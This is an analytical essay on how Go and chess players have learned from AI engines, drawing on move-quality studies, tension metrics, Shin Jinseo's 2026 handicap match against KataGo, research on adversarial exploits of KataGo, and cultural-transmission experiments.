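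Karlsson makes this test sound more decisive than it is. He writes that moves that differ from the engine's accounted for 60 percent of the improvement, but 60 percent is the share of all graded moves that differ. The researchers did not calculate how much of the improvement came from those moves.

So the tests are good evidence that players didn't memorise the engine's exact first choices, but players could still have memorised local patterns. The critique doesn't show that they did. A player who understands a corner sequence and one who only remembers it make the same moves as long as the opponent follows the sequence.

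A better test would look for novelty in each corner instead of on the whole board. Researchers could find positions where an opponent has just departed from every local sequence recorded in human games or engine self-play, and check whether professionals reply better than they did before 2017. Memorised sequences would help little there, although a player could still reply well by intuition without being able to explain why.

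### Why win rates can hide later improvement

The main evidence that players failed to turn engine patterns into better middlegame play is that researchers measured no gains after the opening. But they measured in win rates, which can mislead, as tuesdaybornwhale's own appendix explains. On the blogger's computer, White's chance of winning from an empty board is 60 percent when komi is 7.5 points and 44 percent when it is 6.5, so one point is worth 16 percentage points in an even game. A player whose chance of winning is already down to 10 percent can't lose another 15 percentage points, however bad the next move is.

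Games tend to become more one-sided as they go on, so the same mistake usually lowers a player's win rate less late in a game than early. This makes the opening hard to compare with the middlegame. The blogger thinks it is only a small problem when researchers compare the same stage in different years.

It can distort those comparisons too, if games now stay close for longer. As a hypothetical example, suppose a one-point mistake lowers a player's chance of winning by 16 percentage points in a close game and by 2 in a decided one. If half of all games used to be close at move 120, a mistake at that point lowered it by an average of 9 percentage points. If two thirds are close now, the average is 11.3. Players would have to make about a fifth fewer such mistakes just to keep their average loss the same.

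### Playing more complicated positions

Measuring mistakes in points avoids much of this problem. Cerioli and colleagues did this in an October 2026 study of what they call tension, which is how much the fates of different parts of the board depend on each other.

They start from KataGo's map of expected territory, which gives every intersection a value between −1, for certain White ownership, and +1, for certain Black ownership. They add a stone at a random empty point and see how the map changes. If two groups' prospects tend to change together, the groups are linked, whether they gain together or one gains at the other's expense. The researchers average the results for five random stones, and also measure links between groups and contested areas of empty points. The strength of the link between $i$ and $j$ is

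$$w_{ij} = e^{-d_{ij}/L}\,\left|\overline{\Delta_i \Delta_j}\right|\,\frac{\sqrt{E_i E_j}}{19}$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the change in expected ownership around group or area $i$, and the bar means an average over the random stones. The distance between $i$ and $j$ is $d_{ij}$, and $L$ is a range that shrinks as the board fills up. The weight $E_i$ depends on the group's liberties or the area's size.

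Tension is the largest eigenvalue of the table of these links. It is high when many parts of the board are linked at once. If six groups form three separate pairs, each with a link of strength 1, the tension is 1. If all six are linked to each other at that strength, the tension is 5.

Tension in professional games rose from around 2008 and peaked between 2016 and 2019. Since 2016, professionals have played the middlegame with only slightly less tension than Leela Zero.

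High tension is not in itself a sign of skill. Random moves produce more tension than professional play, and beginners produce even more because they crowd stones together and leave fights unresolved. Amateurs' games become less tense as they improve, so the rise in tension among professionals is a change of style that general improvement would not explain.

Memorised openings could have caused part of that change. The engine version of the 3-3 invasion leaves out exchanges that would settle the corner, so a player who copies it may enter the middlegame with more positions still unsettled. But copying the engine can't explain why tension started rising in 2008, eight years before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol.

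However, players could not raise tension just by copying where engines tend to place their stones. The researchers generated artificial games by choosing moves at random to match various players' habits, such as how far they play from the edge and from the previous move. Games based on the habits of tournament engines had less tension than those based on human habits, although the engines' real games had far more. Scattered stones seem to become strongly linked only when a player coordinates them. Modern professionals probably do some of that coordination themselves, but we can't tell from this how well they do it.

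Error rates are more informative. The team took 200 professional games played since 2016 and 200 games from computer tournaments, and counted a move as an error if it lost more than three points compared with KataGo's choice. Over all positions, professionals made errors on 5 percent of their moves and engines on 21 percent. These figures make the engines look much weaker than they are, because an engine that is well ahead often gives up points to play safely, and one that is hopelessly behind may keep playing desperate moves after a person would have resigned.

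The researchers therefore followed each game only while both players had at least a 10 percent chance of winning. In these positions, professionals made errors on 4.4 percent of moves and engines on 2.1 percent.

Professionals made almost no errors in the first 40 moves, but their error rate rose to 5–10 percent between moves 80 and 150 and nearly 15 percent between moves 170 and 190. The engines' error rate stayed low throughout. Complexity is one likely reason for the difference, but the professionals may also have been tired or short of time.

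The 2.1 percent figure comes from tournament programs that ranged from amateur to superhuman strength, so it isn't the error rate of a superhuman engine. Using KataGo as the judge may also favour programs with a similar design. Engine games stopped being close much earlier, so the engines' figures for later moves come from fewer games.

The study's title credits AI with teaching people to handle complexity, but these error rates can't show that. They cover only professionals who played after 2016, so we can't tell whether earlier professionals made more errors in equally complicated positions. The results suggest that style changed and are compatible with better understanding. To distinguish a change of style from better understanding, researchers would have to compare the points lost before and after 2016 in positions with similar tension.

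### How players study with engines

Game records don't cover what players do at home, so players' own accounts are useful, although they come from a small and unrepresentative group. In a footnote, Karlsson doubts that people learned much from the continuations that programs such as Lizzie display. On internet forums, he had mostly seen players use Lizzie to find the moves where their win rate suddenly dropped. He suggests that they may have improved through "massive input", absorbing so many engine moves that they could recognise good ones without reasoning through them. He thinks the simple rules that people use to explain their moves may even have held them back.

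A strong amateur commenting on Karlsson's essay argued that ordinary forum users are a poor guide to how top players study, and described a more active method. Suppose an engine recommends a move that seems to have an obvious refutation, but the opponent never plays it in the engine's main line. The student plays the refutation anyway, checks the engine's response, and discovers that the refutation fails because of one particular stone nearby, which shows the student something about when the recommended move works.

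This method could plausibly help a player go from copying a move to adapting it. It also shows one way access to Leela Zero could have helped more than records of AlphaGo's games. As the commenter pointed out, the method doesn't contradict Karlsson's idea, since studying many such lines also trains a player's intuition. It works only for students strong enough to understand the engine's answers.

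Engines make it easy to skip that work. The Go teacher antti (2020), in *Impact of Go AI on the Professional Go World*, largely agrees with his own teacher, who compares learning moves directly from an engine to memorising joseki. Both antti and tuesdaybornwhale admit feeling tempted to rely on the engine instead of thinking for themselves.

The blogger also describes an acquaintance who reached the top rank on an online server and explained in detail how AI had made this possible. His games showed that he had cheated in every one. He had mistaken access to good moves for an ability to find them. This is weak evidence about professionals in supervised tournaments, but it shows why people's reports of their own understanding need checking.

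Accounts of professional training differ. Lee Hajin, a professional, wrote in an essay that everyone was trying to imitate the AI style and that professionals judged each other by how well they did it. In his reply, antti agreed that engine-inspired moves had become common, but compared the players to ancient Greek mathematicians who had just received a graphing calculator. He said they would play with it for a while and then get used to it.

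Six years later, Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* still describes professionals who train every day by replicating KataGo's moves instead of developing their own style. It reports that Shin Jinseo, the world's top player, matches AI's choices more than 37 percent of the time. That figure is weak evidence of copying, because professionals matched KataGo's first choice on about 40 percent of early moves in games going back to 1950, long before they could have copied it. The two figures may cover different stages of the game and use different engine settings, but players can clearly reach 37 percent without an engine to imitate.

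### Which levels of understanding have professionals reached?

Professionals have recognised that many engine strategies work and have copied them. The evidence that they can adapt those strategies is good but less direct. Apart from the gains that seem to continue beyond the early opening, the best evidence comes from Nate Morse's interview with Lantz. Morse thinks players learned from the engines that they can break off any pattern early, although people had expected the engines' main influence to be a set of new patterns to copy.

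Morse describes how a player can use this against an opponent who relies on standard replies. The player begins several familiar sequences, leaves them at different points, and returns to them in a different order. Each reply may be normal for its own corner, but together they can leave the opponent with a bad position. A player who has memorised the standard replies still has to judge when to depart from them.

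Morse thinks top players now rely less on long memorised joseki and more on general principles of how engines approach the opening. Choi's team found a narrower range of corner patterns, which is compatible with Morse's view because the team compared only the first eight moves, and players could continue differently after that. But Morse, a teacher, admits he doesn't know in detail how top professionals study. Some long sequences also remain essential, including one that Shin Jinseo had memorised and used in the second game of his 2026 match with KataGo.

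Players vary much more in whether they can explain the strategies. The commenter on Karlsson's essay recommends Michael Redmond's videos, where Redmond explores an engine's alternatives at length and relates them to similar positions from his own experience. Players can test this kind of explanation by changing a nearby stone and checking whether the recommended move changes as expected. By contrast, Morse says many weaker players have become too confident about which move is right because KataGo agrees with it. If they look at the answer first, they never form a question of their own.

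Players judging positions without an engine need to know when its preference matters to them. KataGo's main developer, commenting on antti's article, wrote that engines often dismiss opening moves that turn out to be only one or two percentage points worse when someone tries them. A player who understands such a move, and has studied it more than the opponent has, may do better with it than with the engine's choice. On this view, some departures from the engine's choices are good judgement about human play, even though they count as small mistakes in a measure of decision quality.

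Judging a whole position remains difficult even for the best player. Morse thinks Shin Jinseo calculates sequences at least as well as KataGo did in their match. But at the end of the calculation, one line may seem to win by seven points and a completely different one by eight or nine. Shin can see both positions but can't reliably tell which is better, while KataGo judges them far more accurately. Shin sometimes rejects KataGo's recommendation in his commentaries, but Morse doesn't say how often later analysis has proved Shin right.

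## How far behind the machines is the best human player in 2026?

By rating alone, the best human is far behind. Beheim cites a rating of 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero and notes that no human has reached 3,900. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 1,285 points lower would win about one even game in 1,600.

That figure is uncertain because AlphaGo Zero earned its rating against other DeepMind programs, and only a few dozen games connect those programs to human players. In 2017 AlphaGo won all 60 of its online games as Master and all three against Ke Jie. Those results make a gap much below 500 points unlikely, but they are consistent with a gap of either 800 or 1,600. Games between related programs can also inflate rating gaps, because a new version may beat its predecessor almost every time by exploiting a weakness that people would not know how to exploit.

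Human ratings don't show how much people have improved since 2016, because professionals earn them against each other and an improvement they all shared would not appear. Live in the Future's *The World's Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI* gives Shin Jinseo's rating as 3,697 and Lee Sedol's in 2016 as about 3,540, and attributes the whole difference to AI. Handicap games are more informative than this comparison of ratings.

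### Three games in July 2026

Shin played KataGo in Seoul on 17, 19 and 21 July 2026. He started with two stones on the board and KataGo got only half a point of komi, which gave him a lead of about 18 points. *신진서 “AI를 이긴 것이 아니라… 격차를 줄였다는 확신”* (김, 2026) reports that Shin chose this handicap himself and expected even that to be hard. *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (羊城晚报, 2026) reported on the day of the first game that in training he had never beaten KataGo with two stones and had a chance only with three.

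The conditions also favoured Shin. He had five hours per game and then 30 seconds per move. KataGo ran on four Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics cards, had 20 seconds per move, and had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that the organisers intended the handicap and time advantage together to give both sides a roughly equal chance.

KataGo's handicap mode was off as well. Nate Morse, the Go teacher, told Lantz that this mode comes from training games where one copy of KataGo searches much more deeply than the other, for example with 800 simulations per move against 50. The stronger copy learns aggressive moves that a weaker opponent probably can't refute. Without the mode, KataGo plays as if its opponent were equally strong, even when it starts 18 points behind.

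In game one, KataGo used move 3 to approach one of Black's corners from three spaces away, when players normally approach from one or two. Shin said afterwards that his preparation had come to nothing and that he had wanted to ask for a restart. By Morse's account, he took the move as a sign that KataGo was trying to exploit him, so he played too defensively and later fought too aggressively to make up for it. At move 90 he made a small mistake in the centre. KataGo punished it at once, and Shin then had to try to kill a white group. He failed, later lost a large group of his own, and resigned.

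Morse finds the third move very unusual for KataGo without handicap mode, though a small random element in its search makes it possible. The move seems to have hurt Shin by unsettling him. He made no mistakes in the opening, according to 羊城晚报, although his lead was already shrinking.

Shin started game two with the "flying knife", a long joseki that fills a large part of the board. *알파고 이후 10년, 다시 만나는 인공지능과 인간* (정, 2026) reports that Shin had prepared his strategy for more than a month. Professionals still make mistakes in this joseki after years of study, but Shin had memorised KataGo's answers and, in Morse's view, played it perfectly. Because the joseki left less of the board to play on, KataGo had fewer chances to catch up.

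Morse thinks KataGo entered the joseki because it predicted that a person would make a mistake. That is doubtful, since without handicap mode its search models an opponent of its own strength. It may have rated the sequence no worse than the alternatives.

The game was decided after the joseki. KataGo attacked in the middlegame, and Shin admitted he thought for a while that he was losing. He survived the fight and won by 4.5 points after 299 moves, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Morse says no one had survived such a fight against KataGo before, but he thinks handicap mode could have made the fight harder and might have won KataGo the game.

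Game three was calmer. 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) describes a contest for territory with no fierce middlegame fighting. Before move 100, Shin felt sure he would win. He gave up small parts of his lead to keep the position simple, and won by 11.5 points after 221 moves.

### What the margins show

Shin started with a lead of about 18.5 points, so KataGo gained 14 points on him in game two and 7 in game three. Shin therefore lost an average of about a tenth of a point per move in game two, and less in game three. By comparison, the error rate Cerioli and colleagues found in close professional games implies that each player makes nearly five mistakes of more than three points in a game of average length. Morse saw no move by Shin in game three that he would call a mistake.

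Morse said he didn't believe Shin could hold KataGo close in a game without komi, although he pointed out that a loss of 7 points seems to imply this, since fair komi is about 7.5 points. A player who is 18 points ahead can give up a point to settle a dangerous area. In an even game, Shin would have no such lead and would have to enter complicated positions to keep up. Shin told 김 that people playing their best can hardly hold out in even games.

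Live in the Future concludes from the three margins that the gap depends on style and is largest when the human fights. That is plausible, but three games are too few to establish it. Shin was also learning about his opponent from one game to the next, and the openings differed.

The best comparison is with FineArt, an engine from the Chinese company Tencent that professionals can challenge online with a two-stone handicap and one minute per move. Morse estimates that FineArt wins about 90 percent of these games, and slightly fewer against the best players. When a professional wins, the margin is usually 0.5 to 3.5 points.

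| Opponent and conditions | Human results with two stones |
|---|---|
| FineArt, one minute per move | About 10 percent won |
| KataGo, Shin's training games | None won before the match |
| KataGo, July 2026, five hours for Shin | Two of three won |

If Shin's chance had been 12 percent in each game, he would have won at least two of three only about 4 percent of the time. So the slower games, his preparation and KataGo's settings probably mattered, though he may have been lucky. Two wins in three games are compatible with a true winning chance between about 10 and 99 percent.

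### Reading and judgement

Morse thinks Shin calculates, or "reads" in Go terms, at least as well as KataGo but judges positions less accurately. He told Lantz that this applies to all three games.

To judge a position, people first count the territory each side has nearly secured, which can be as much as 60 points each. Then they estimate what the remaining strong and weak stones are worth. If Black is 30 points behind in territory but has powerful stones facing the centre, Black has to judge whether those stones can earn another 30 points, and even a strong player does this partly by feeling. KataGo's network instead makes a single estimate from the whole board.

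At Shin's level, a one-point mistake is almost severe, according to Morse, and people lose to engines mostly through many errors of judgement, each losing perhaps 0.2 points and too small to notice. A player who keeps choosing the slightly worse of two good positions can lose ten points without ever misreading a sequence.

KataGo's main developer has also said that professionals can occasionally out-calculate engines in sharp fights, which gives Morse's view some support. That view is harder to reconcile with how people play against engines. Morse himself says that a person who fights an engine has usually already lost, and Shin won game three by avoiding fights. Both could be true if a fight produces so many possible outcomes that the hard part is judging them. Shin also had five hours to read, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move.

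The engine's judgement comes from search as well as from its network. AlphaGo Zero was far weaker without search, which averages the evaluations of many later positions. An engine's advantage in judgement therefore comes partly from a great deal of automatic reading. Researchers could test reading and judgement separately by giving Shin and KataGo tactical problems with known answers, and then comparing their score estimates in quiet positions that require little reading.

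If Morse is right, the gap is hard for people to close. A professional who misreads a sequence can usually find the mistake afterwards and learn from it. But a misjudgement of 0.2 points causes no visible failure, and an engine's correction is only a number, with no explanation.

### How often Shin plays the engine's move

Korean fans call Shin "Shintelligence". 羊城晚报 reports that he spends more than ten hours a day with AI and that 37.5 percent of his moves match the AI's recommendation, compared with an average of 28.5 percent. Live in the Future traces the percentages to a 2022 study by the Korean Baduk League, the country's professional Go league, so they may not describe his play in 2026.

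The difference shows that Shin's choices resemble an engine's more than his rivals' do, but it doesn't show that he copied the engine or measure how good his other moves are. Suppose two players each match the engine on 37.5 of every 100 moves. If the first loses an average of 0.2 points on each of the other moves, he gives up about 12 points per 100 moves. If the second loses an average of 1.5, he gives up about 94.

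Live in the Future calls Shin's victory a paradox, because the player who most resembled KataGo won by abandoning its approach. That account doesn't fit game two, where he relied on a sequence memorised from KataGo, but it fits his plan for game three better. Shin said after the match that copying AI moves had led him into heavy fighting and easy losses, and that he had learned to build positions in his own style.

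These remarks suggest a kind of judgement that match rates don't measure. KataGo's preferred move is best for a player who can handle everything that follows. Shin had to decide when a slightly worse move would leave him with a game he could manage, and he judged this well enough to win twice. He told Kim that people should try to understand AI instead of imitating it.

### Blind spots in KataGo

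Before Shin's win, an amateur had beaten KataGo in even games, using a method that another program had discovered. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* nevertheless calls Shin the first human to defeat KataGo.

Tony Wang and colleagues published that method in 2023. They trained a program, called an adversary, specifically to beat KataGo. Their project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that the adversary won 97.3 percent of games against a KataGo network running 4,096 simulations per move, a setting they consider superhuman.

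In one game on the site, the adversary plays mostly on the second and third lines and lets KataGo dominate the centre. It also leaves some stones that look dead, and at move 74 it starts using them to surround a KataGo group. Over more than 100 moves, it draws KataGo into forming a ring, a group that loops around and connects to itself. KataGo doesn't detect that the ring is in danger. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested that engines have trouble judging whether such groups are alive. These groups are normally very rare.

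A program found a strategy that no human had used against Go engines. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned it well enough to beat KataGo in new games without a computer's help. People could also explain roughly why it worked. This is direct evidence that humans can understand some strategies found by machines.

But this strategy may not be typical. Morse points out to Lantz that it became famous partly because it was easy to follow, and he believes that KataGo has many other weaknesses that are harder to understand. The researchers were also looking for a way to make an engine fail, which can be much simpler than playing well against everyone.

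KataGo's developers then trained it on such positions. Morse says that the most obvious attacks are now "sort of patched" and that anyone who tries the old method will fail. But in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences: training on hand-made positions, repeated training against new adversaries, and a different type of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three, mostly with variations on the ring. Current versions of KataGo may therefore resist the published attack but still be vulnerable to a new one.

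Morse is confident that Shin did not use this weakness. Shin's wins are evidence about ordinary Go. Pelrine's wins show that an engine can be far ahead of people in almost every position and still misjudge one that a person understands.

### Is the gap closing?

Shin's match is the clearest measurement so far, but no one had played an earlier match under the same conditions, so it can't show a trend. There isn't yet enough evidence to tell whether humans are catching up, staying a steady distance behind or reaching a limit.

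A rough comparison suggests that the best human players have narrowed the gap. Sun reported in 2017 that the AlphaGo version that beat Ke Jie could give the 2016 version three stones. The 2016 version had beaten Lee, so the best humans of the time should have needed at least three stones against the newer one. Shin won with two stones against an engine that is probably stronger still, which would mean an improvement of at least one stone, or about 14 points, in nine years.

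Several things weaken this estimate. Handicaps and ratings from games between programs may not apply to people. Shin had far more time than KataGo, which played without its handicap mode. In fast games against FineArt, nearly every professional still needs more than two stones, which would fit little or no improvement since 2017.

KataGo has also changed. In 2019, Wu described a network trained for a week as probably at the level of a strong professional, or perhaps barely superhuman. Volunteers have since contributed computing power to KataGo's training. If the gap had stayed at two stones, people would have improved along with KataGo. To measure that improvement, Shin would have to play an old version under fixed conditions.

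Engines may have little room left to improve. Morse thinks KataGo is within one stone of perfect play, and perhaps within 7 or 8 points, partly because the best engines beat each other so narrowly. That is weak evidence, because engines trained in similar ways could make the same mistakes and never punish them. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) uses a stricter test, in which KataGo plays endgame puzzles against a program that can calculate the perfect answer. But those puzzles are much simpler than a whole game.

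If Morse is right, the next decade of Go will test human limits better than the last. In the model of lags and ceilings, people fall behind because machines keep improving, so the gap should shrink once machines have little left to learn. If the best players still need a two-stone handicap after another ten years of study, a ceiling on human judgement will become much more likely, though they could still be learning very slowly.

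The match's sponsors hope to hold it every year. Morse says they may make KataGo stronger each time by letting it think during its opponent's turns and switching on handicap mode. That would test how far Shin can go, but each change would make it harder to tell whether people are improving. Playing at least one game a year against the 2026 version, under the 2026 rules, would avoid this problem.

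## What do chess and laboratory experiments show about learning from machines?

The Go record is still too short to show whether players are learning slowly or have reached a limit. Chess players have practised against computers since the late 1970s, and commercial engines caught up with the best humans by the mid-2000s. Laboratory experiments cover much shorter periods, but researchers can decide who learns from a machine and then take the machine away.

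### Training with weak chess computers

Chess computers went on sale in 1977. They became popular in Western countries, but microchip shortages kept them out of the Soviet Union, according to the podcast *Mastering the Game* (2023). In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) used such differences in access to estimate how much the machines helped, with data on over 20,000 players and over 500,000 tournament games.

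Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024) report in *Computers and chess masters* that during the 1980s West German players, who had access to chess computers, improved more than Soviet players, who did not. Only players weaker than the available computers benefited. The computers are a likely cause, because most other differences between the two countries would have affected stronger players too. Go professionals likewise gained nothing measurable from Crazy Stone, a program far weaker than they were.

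The chess computers helped mainly by serving as training partners when human ones were scarce. Gaessler and Piezunka found that they were an imperfect substitute because players who trained with them did not learn to exploit the peculiar mistakes that people make and computers do not. Go professionals who train mostly with engines may have the same weakness. Studies of decision quality would not show it because they compare each move only with the engine's choice.

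### Elite chess after Deep Blue

Bilalić and colleagues studied elite chess games from 1985 to 2021. For each year they took the 20 highest-rated players overall, the top 20 under age 20 and the top 20 over 65. They compared 11.6 million moves by these players and their opponents with the choices of Stockfish 16, a current engine. They left out the first ten moves of each game, which are mostly well-known theory at this level, and everything after move 60.

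| Group | Quality of decisions, 1985 to 2021 |
|---|---|
| Top 20 overall | Flat until the mid-1990s, then slowly better until the early 2010s |
| Top 20 under age 20 | Better from the start, with a jump around 1999 and slower gains until the early 2010s |
| Top 20 over age 65 | No lasting gain until the mid-2010s, then better |

The top players began to improve around the time of Deep Blue's victory in 1997. But nobody could practise with Deep Blue, so the gains must have come from other changes at the time, such as stronger engines for home computers, game databases and the internet. The study can't separate the effects of these changes. The jump among juniors fits the pattern in Go, where younger professionals also gained most.

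Between 1995 and 2010, the rate at which the top 20 players chose the engine's move rose by only around 2 percent. Strittmatter and colleagues had earlier found a gain of more than 8 percent, but they studied only world champions and their opponents. The quality of the top players' moves correlated with the strength of the best available engine (0.75 for accuracy). This is weak evidence that stronger engines improved play, because any two things that mostly rose over the same decades would be correlated.

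Young players also reached a high level at younger ages. Bobby Fischer became a grandmaster, the highest title in chess, at 15 years and 6 months in 1958, and nobody beat that record until 1991. By 2002 the record was 12 years and 7 months, and it has since fallen by only three months.

Engines based on neural networks had no such visible effect. DeepMind published ten of AlphaZero's games in December 2017 and about 200 more a year later, and an open-source engine of the same type became available in 2018. *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters*, an analysis of 2.8 million decisions, reported substantial improvement in the late 2010s, but the larger study did not confirm it. The top players and the juniors played somewhat worse in 2020 and 2021, perhaps because of faster games and the pandemic. The oldest group improved, but its gains began before the new engines arrived, and its early figures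 are based on few games.

Magnus Carlsen, then the world champion, said in 2019 that AlphaZero had made him "a very different player in terms of style". He began to give up pieces more often for long-term advantages, and went 125 games without a loss between 2018 and 2020. Measured against Stockfish, however, his play in 2018 and 2019 was slightly worse than at his peak in 2012 and 2013. He seems to have adopted ideas from AlphaZero without making better moves on average.

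Go may have changed much more than chess because its professionals suddenly had much more to learn from machines. Bilalić and colleagues point out that before AlphaZero, the best chess engines were already about 200 Elo points stronger than any human, and that neural networks added less than 30 points. Chess players had been learning from superior engines for a decade, whereas Go programs went from far below the best professionals to far above them within a few years. The chess study also left out the first ten moves, and Go professionals improved most in the opening.

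The levelling off in the early 2010s could reflect the ceiling expected under the event-horizon argument. By then, elite players had had access for years to engines that beat them easily, and many had grown up with such engines. It could also reflect the limits of the measure, which runs from 0 to 100 percent, since some players already averaged 97 percent over a whole year. Players may also have chosen harder positions as their opponents became better prepared, which would hide any gain in skill.

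### People still simplify sooner

In *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess*, Cerioli, Lee and Servedio (2025) compared 1,200 grandmaster games with 1,200 tournament games between Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, a self-taught engine. They calculated tension from a table that links each piece to the enemy pieces it can capture, the friendly pieces it protects and the empty squares where it could recapture. Cerioli's team later used a table of links to calculate tension in Go.

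In human games, tension builds until about the 20th move by each side, while players follow openings they know. After that, people exchange pieces and simplify, while engines keep more pieces on the board and tension falls more slowly. The study is inconsistent about whether human or engine games reach the higher peak, but tension clearly lasts longer in engine games.

The researchers also added up the tension over the first 150 half-moves of each game. For people, this total rises almost in a straight line with rating, from beginners at 1,000 Elo to experts at 2,700. It is higher in rapid games than in blitz, where players have only a few minutes, and highest when grandmasters play at the slowest time controls. Extra time seems to help, so part of the limit is speed. Time should make little difference if people simplified only because they could not keep enough pieces in mind. The total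 is a rough guide, though, because longer games have more moves to add up.

Cerioli and colleagues suggest that limited memory and attention push people to simplify, but they measured neither. Simplifying can also be good judgement. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) concludes that engine evaluations often have limited practical value for people. An engine may rate a complicated position as equal because it can find the only move that keeps the game level at each turn. A player who expects to miss one of those moves is right to avoid the position.

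The gap in chess is surprising, because Go professionals now play the middlegame with almost as much tension as Leela Zero, and chess players have trained with engines for many more years. The human chess games came from an archive of both historical and modern play, which may explain part of the gap. Nobody has checked whether grandmasters have moved toward the engines' style over time.

### A machine's solution that people dropped

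Game records cannot show whether people would keep using a machine's strategy without the machine, because engines never went away. Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* by giving 177 people puzzles to solve. Each puzzle was a network of six points joined by arrows, and each arrow was worth between −100 and 140 points. Players had 15 seconds to choose a path of eight moves that earned as many points as possible.

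People playing such puzzles tend to stop considering a path once they see a large loss on it, which can lead them to reject the best path. A path that loses 100 points and then gains 140 twice is worth 180, three times as much as one that gains 20 on each of three moves. The researchers built an algorithm with the opposite tendency. They tuned it to score about as well as a person, so it was not superhuman, but it did well on puzzles where fear of losses lowers people's scores.

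The players worked in chains of eight. Each player watched the previous player's path, saw its score and then attempted the same puzzle. For each of 800 puzzles, one chain was entirely human and another had the algorithm in the second position. The players didn't know whether the path they saw came from a person or a machine.

On the puzzles that suited the algorithm, the next person scored 31 points more than the person in the same place in the human chain. For the person after that, the estimated gain was 13 points and no longer statistically significant. From the fifth place on, the researchers found no difference.

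When a machine's path and a human's path had equal scores, people copied about 17 percent fewer of the machine's moves. Prejudice against machines cannot explain this, because people did not know which paths came from a machine. They also copied other people's paths less when those paths included large losses. So the machine's solutions disappeared because people avoided moves with large losses, even when they could see that such moves had led to a good score.

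### A machine's strategy that lasted

The second experiment gave people better conditions for learning. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,155 people online and formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the eight first-generation players were machines. All players in later generations were human.

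The networks were larger, with 12 nodes, and players made ten moves. A player who avoided losses could earn at most 200 points per move, or 2,000 in total. A player who accepted three losses of 50 could then make moves worth 400, for a maximum of 2,650. The machines found this strategy in under five minutes by practising on 1,000 networks, while people in the first generation spent five minutes on six.

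From the second generation on, each player saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They watched that player's solutions to four networks, repeated them, and then tried the same networks alone. Finally, everyone solved four new networks, and players in the next generation could learn from those solutions.

Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. People learned it in all 15 populations that began with machines, and it survived to the last generation in 9 of them. With so few populations, the true survival rate could be anywhere from about a third to five sixths. The researchers also judged each generation by its top performers, so the strategy could count as surviving even if most people didn't use it.

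The average advantage shrank but did not disappear. People who could learn directly from the machines scored 405 points more than their counterparts in the all-human populations. In the last generation, whose players could learn only from other people, the difference was 229 points, with an uncertainty range of about 70 to 400.

These people did more than copy. Every network was new to them, so they had to adapt the strategy. In each generation, about 30 to 50 percent also wrote that they accepted losses on purpose, which almost nobody wrote in the all-human populations. Later players did not see these notes, so they must have worked out the idea from the moves.

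The experiment did not test whether people could judge when the strategy was wrong, because the researchers had removed the 9 percent of networks where avoiding losses worked better than seeking them. A player who always took the early losses, without knowing why, would have done well on the remaining networks.

| | 2022 experiment | 2026 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Whom people learned from | The previous player | One of five players, chosen by score |
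| Lessons before playing unaided | One path, on the same puzzle | Solutions to four networks, with practice |
| Gain directly after the machine | 31 points, where the best move earned 140 | 405 points, where the best move earned 400 |
| Gain at the end | None found | 229 points |

The two experiments differed in too many ways for us to tell which difference preserved the strategy. The choice of teacher probably mattered, because 87 percent of players in the later experiment picked the highest-scoring one. In the first generation of learners, 90 percent picked a machine. The strategy in the later experiment was also one simple idea that worked on every network, while people in the earlier experiment saw a path that was useful for only one puzzle.

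### Three conditions for lasting adoption

Brinkmann and colleagues argue that a machine's strategy can permanently change human practice if people are unlikely to find it themselves, can learn it and pass it on, and can recognise its advantage. Their computer simulations support this argument, since strategies that were hard to pass on died out, especially when simulated learners could not tell who was doing best. In the simulation from the preprint *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025), machines made no lasting difference when learners chose a teacher at random. However, simulations show only what follows from their assumptions, so these results don't establish how often real strategies meet the conditions.

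Corner play in Go meets the discovery condition. Most of the corner patterns that spread after 2017 had been rare before, even though professionals had studied corners for centuries. The first two moves do not meet it, since people had already found good choices for them. That may be one reason those moves changed so little.

The advantage of a Go move is much harder to see than a score in a laboratory experiment. AlphaGo's victories did not show which of its moves were responsible. Engines that players could run themselves solved this problem by giving each move a numerical score, which may partly explain why seeing an engine's analysis helped.

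The evidence is mixed on whether people can learn AI strategies and pass them on. Professionals have learned the corner sequences and can teach them, but even Shin Jinseo has trouble judging a whole board as accurately as KataGo. In pilot studies, Brinkmann and colleagues found that people could not learn or pass on strategies that required long, exact sequences of actions. But their participants typically spent about 14 minutes on the task, whereas Go professionals memorise such sequences as part of their work, so what people can learn depends partly on how long they study.

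Supporters of the event-horizon argument could accept the whole framework and still say that the strategies of strong enough machines will fail to meet this condition. Thomas Eisenmann, one of the lead researchers, similarly says in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *How AI can contribute to human cultural evolution* (2026) that machine discoveries can help people develop new skills if they are comprehensible. The 2026 experiment shows that a strategy can be very hard for people to find and still easy to learn. Because the researchers designed their strategy to be learnable, the experiment does not show that this is true of every strategy.

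The condition is also circular, and can't be used to predict anything, if the only evidence that people can learn a strategy is that they have learned it. Researchers need a way to measure in advance how hard a strategy is to learn. They could check whether another AI system can learn the idea from a few examples, as researchers did before teaching AlphaZero's chess concepts to grandmasters.

### Machines as sources, teachers and judges

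The conditions come from the theory of cultural evolution, in which practices change as people produce new variants, pass them on and select among them. *Machine Culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) applies this theory to intelligent machines. Machines produce new variants, such as game strategies, art and scientific results, and chatbots have become a new way to pass culture on. Machines can also influence selection, as when software ranks videos and news and so affects which ones people see.

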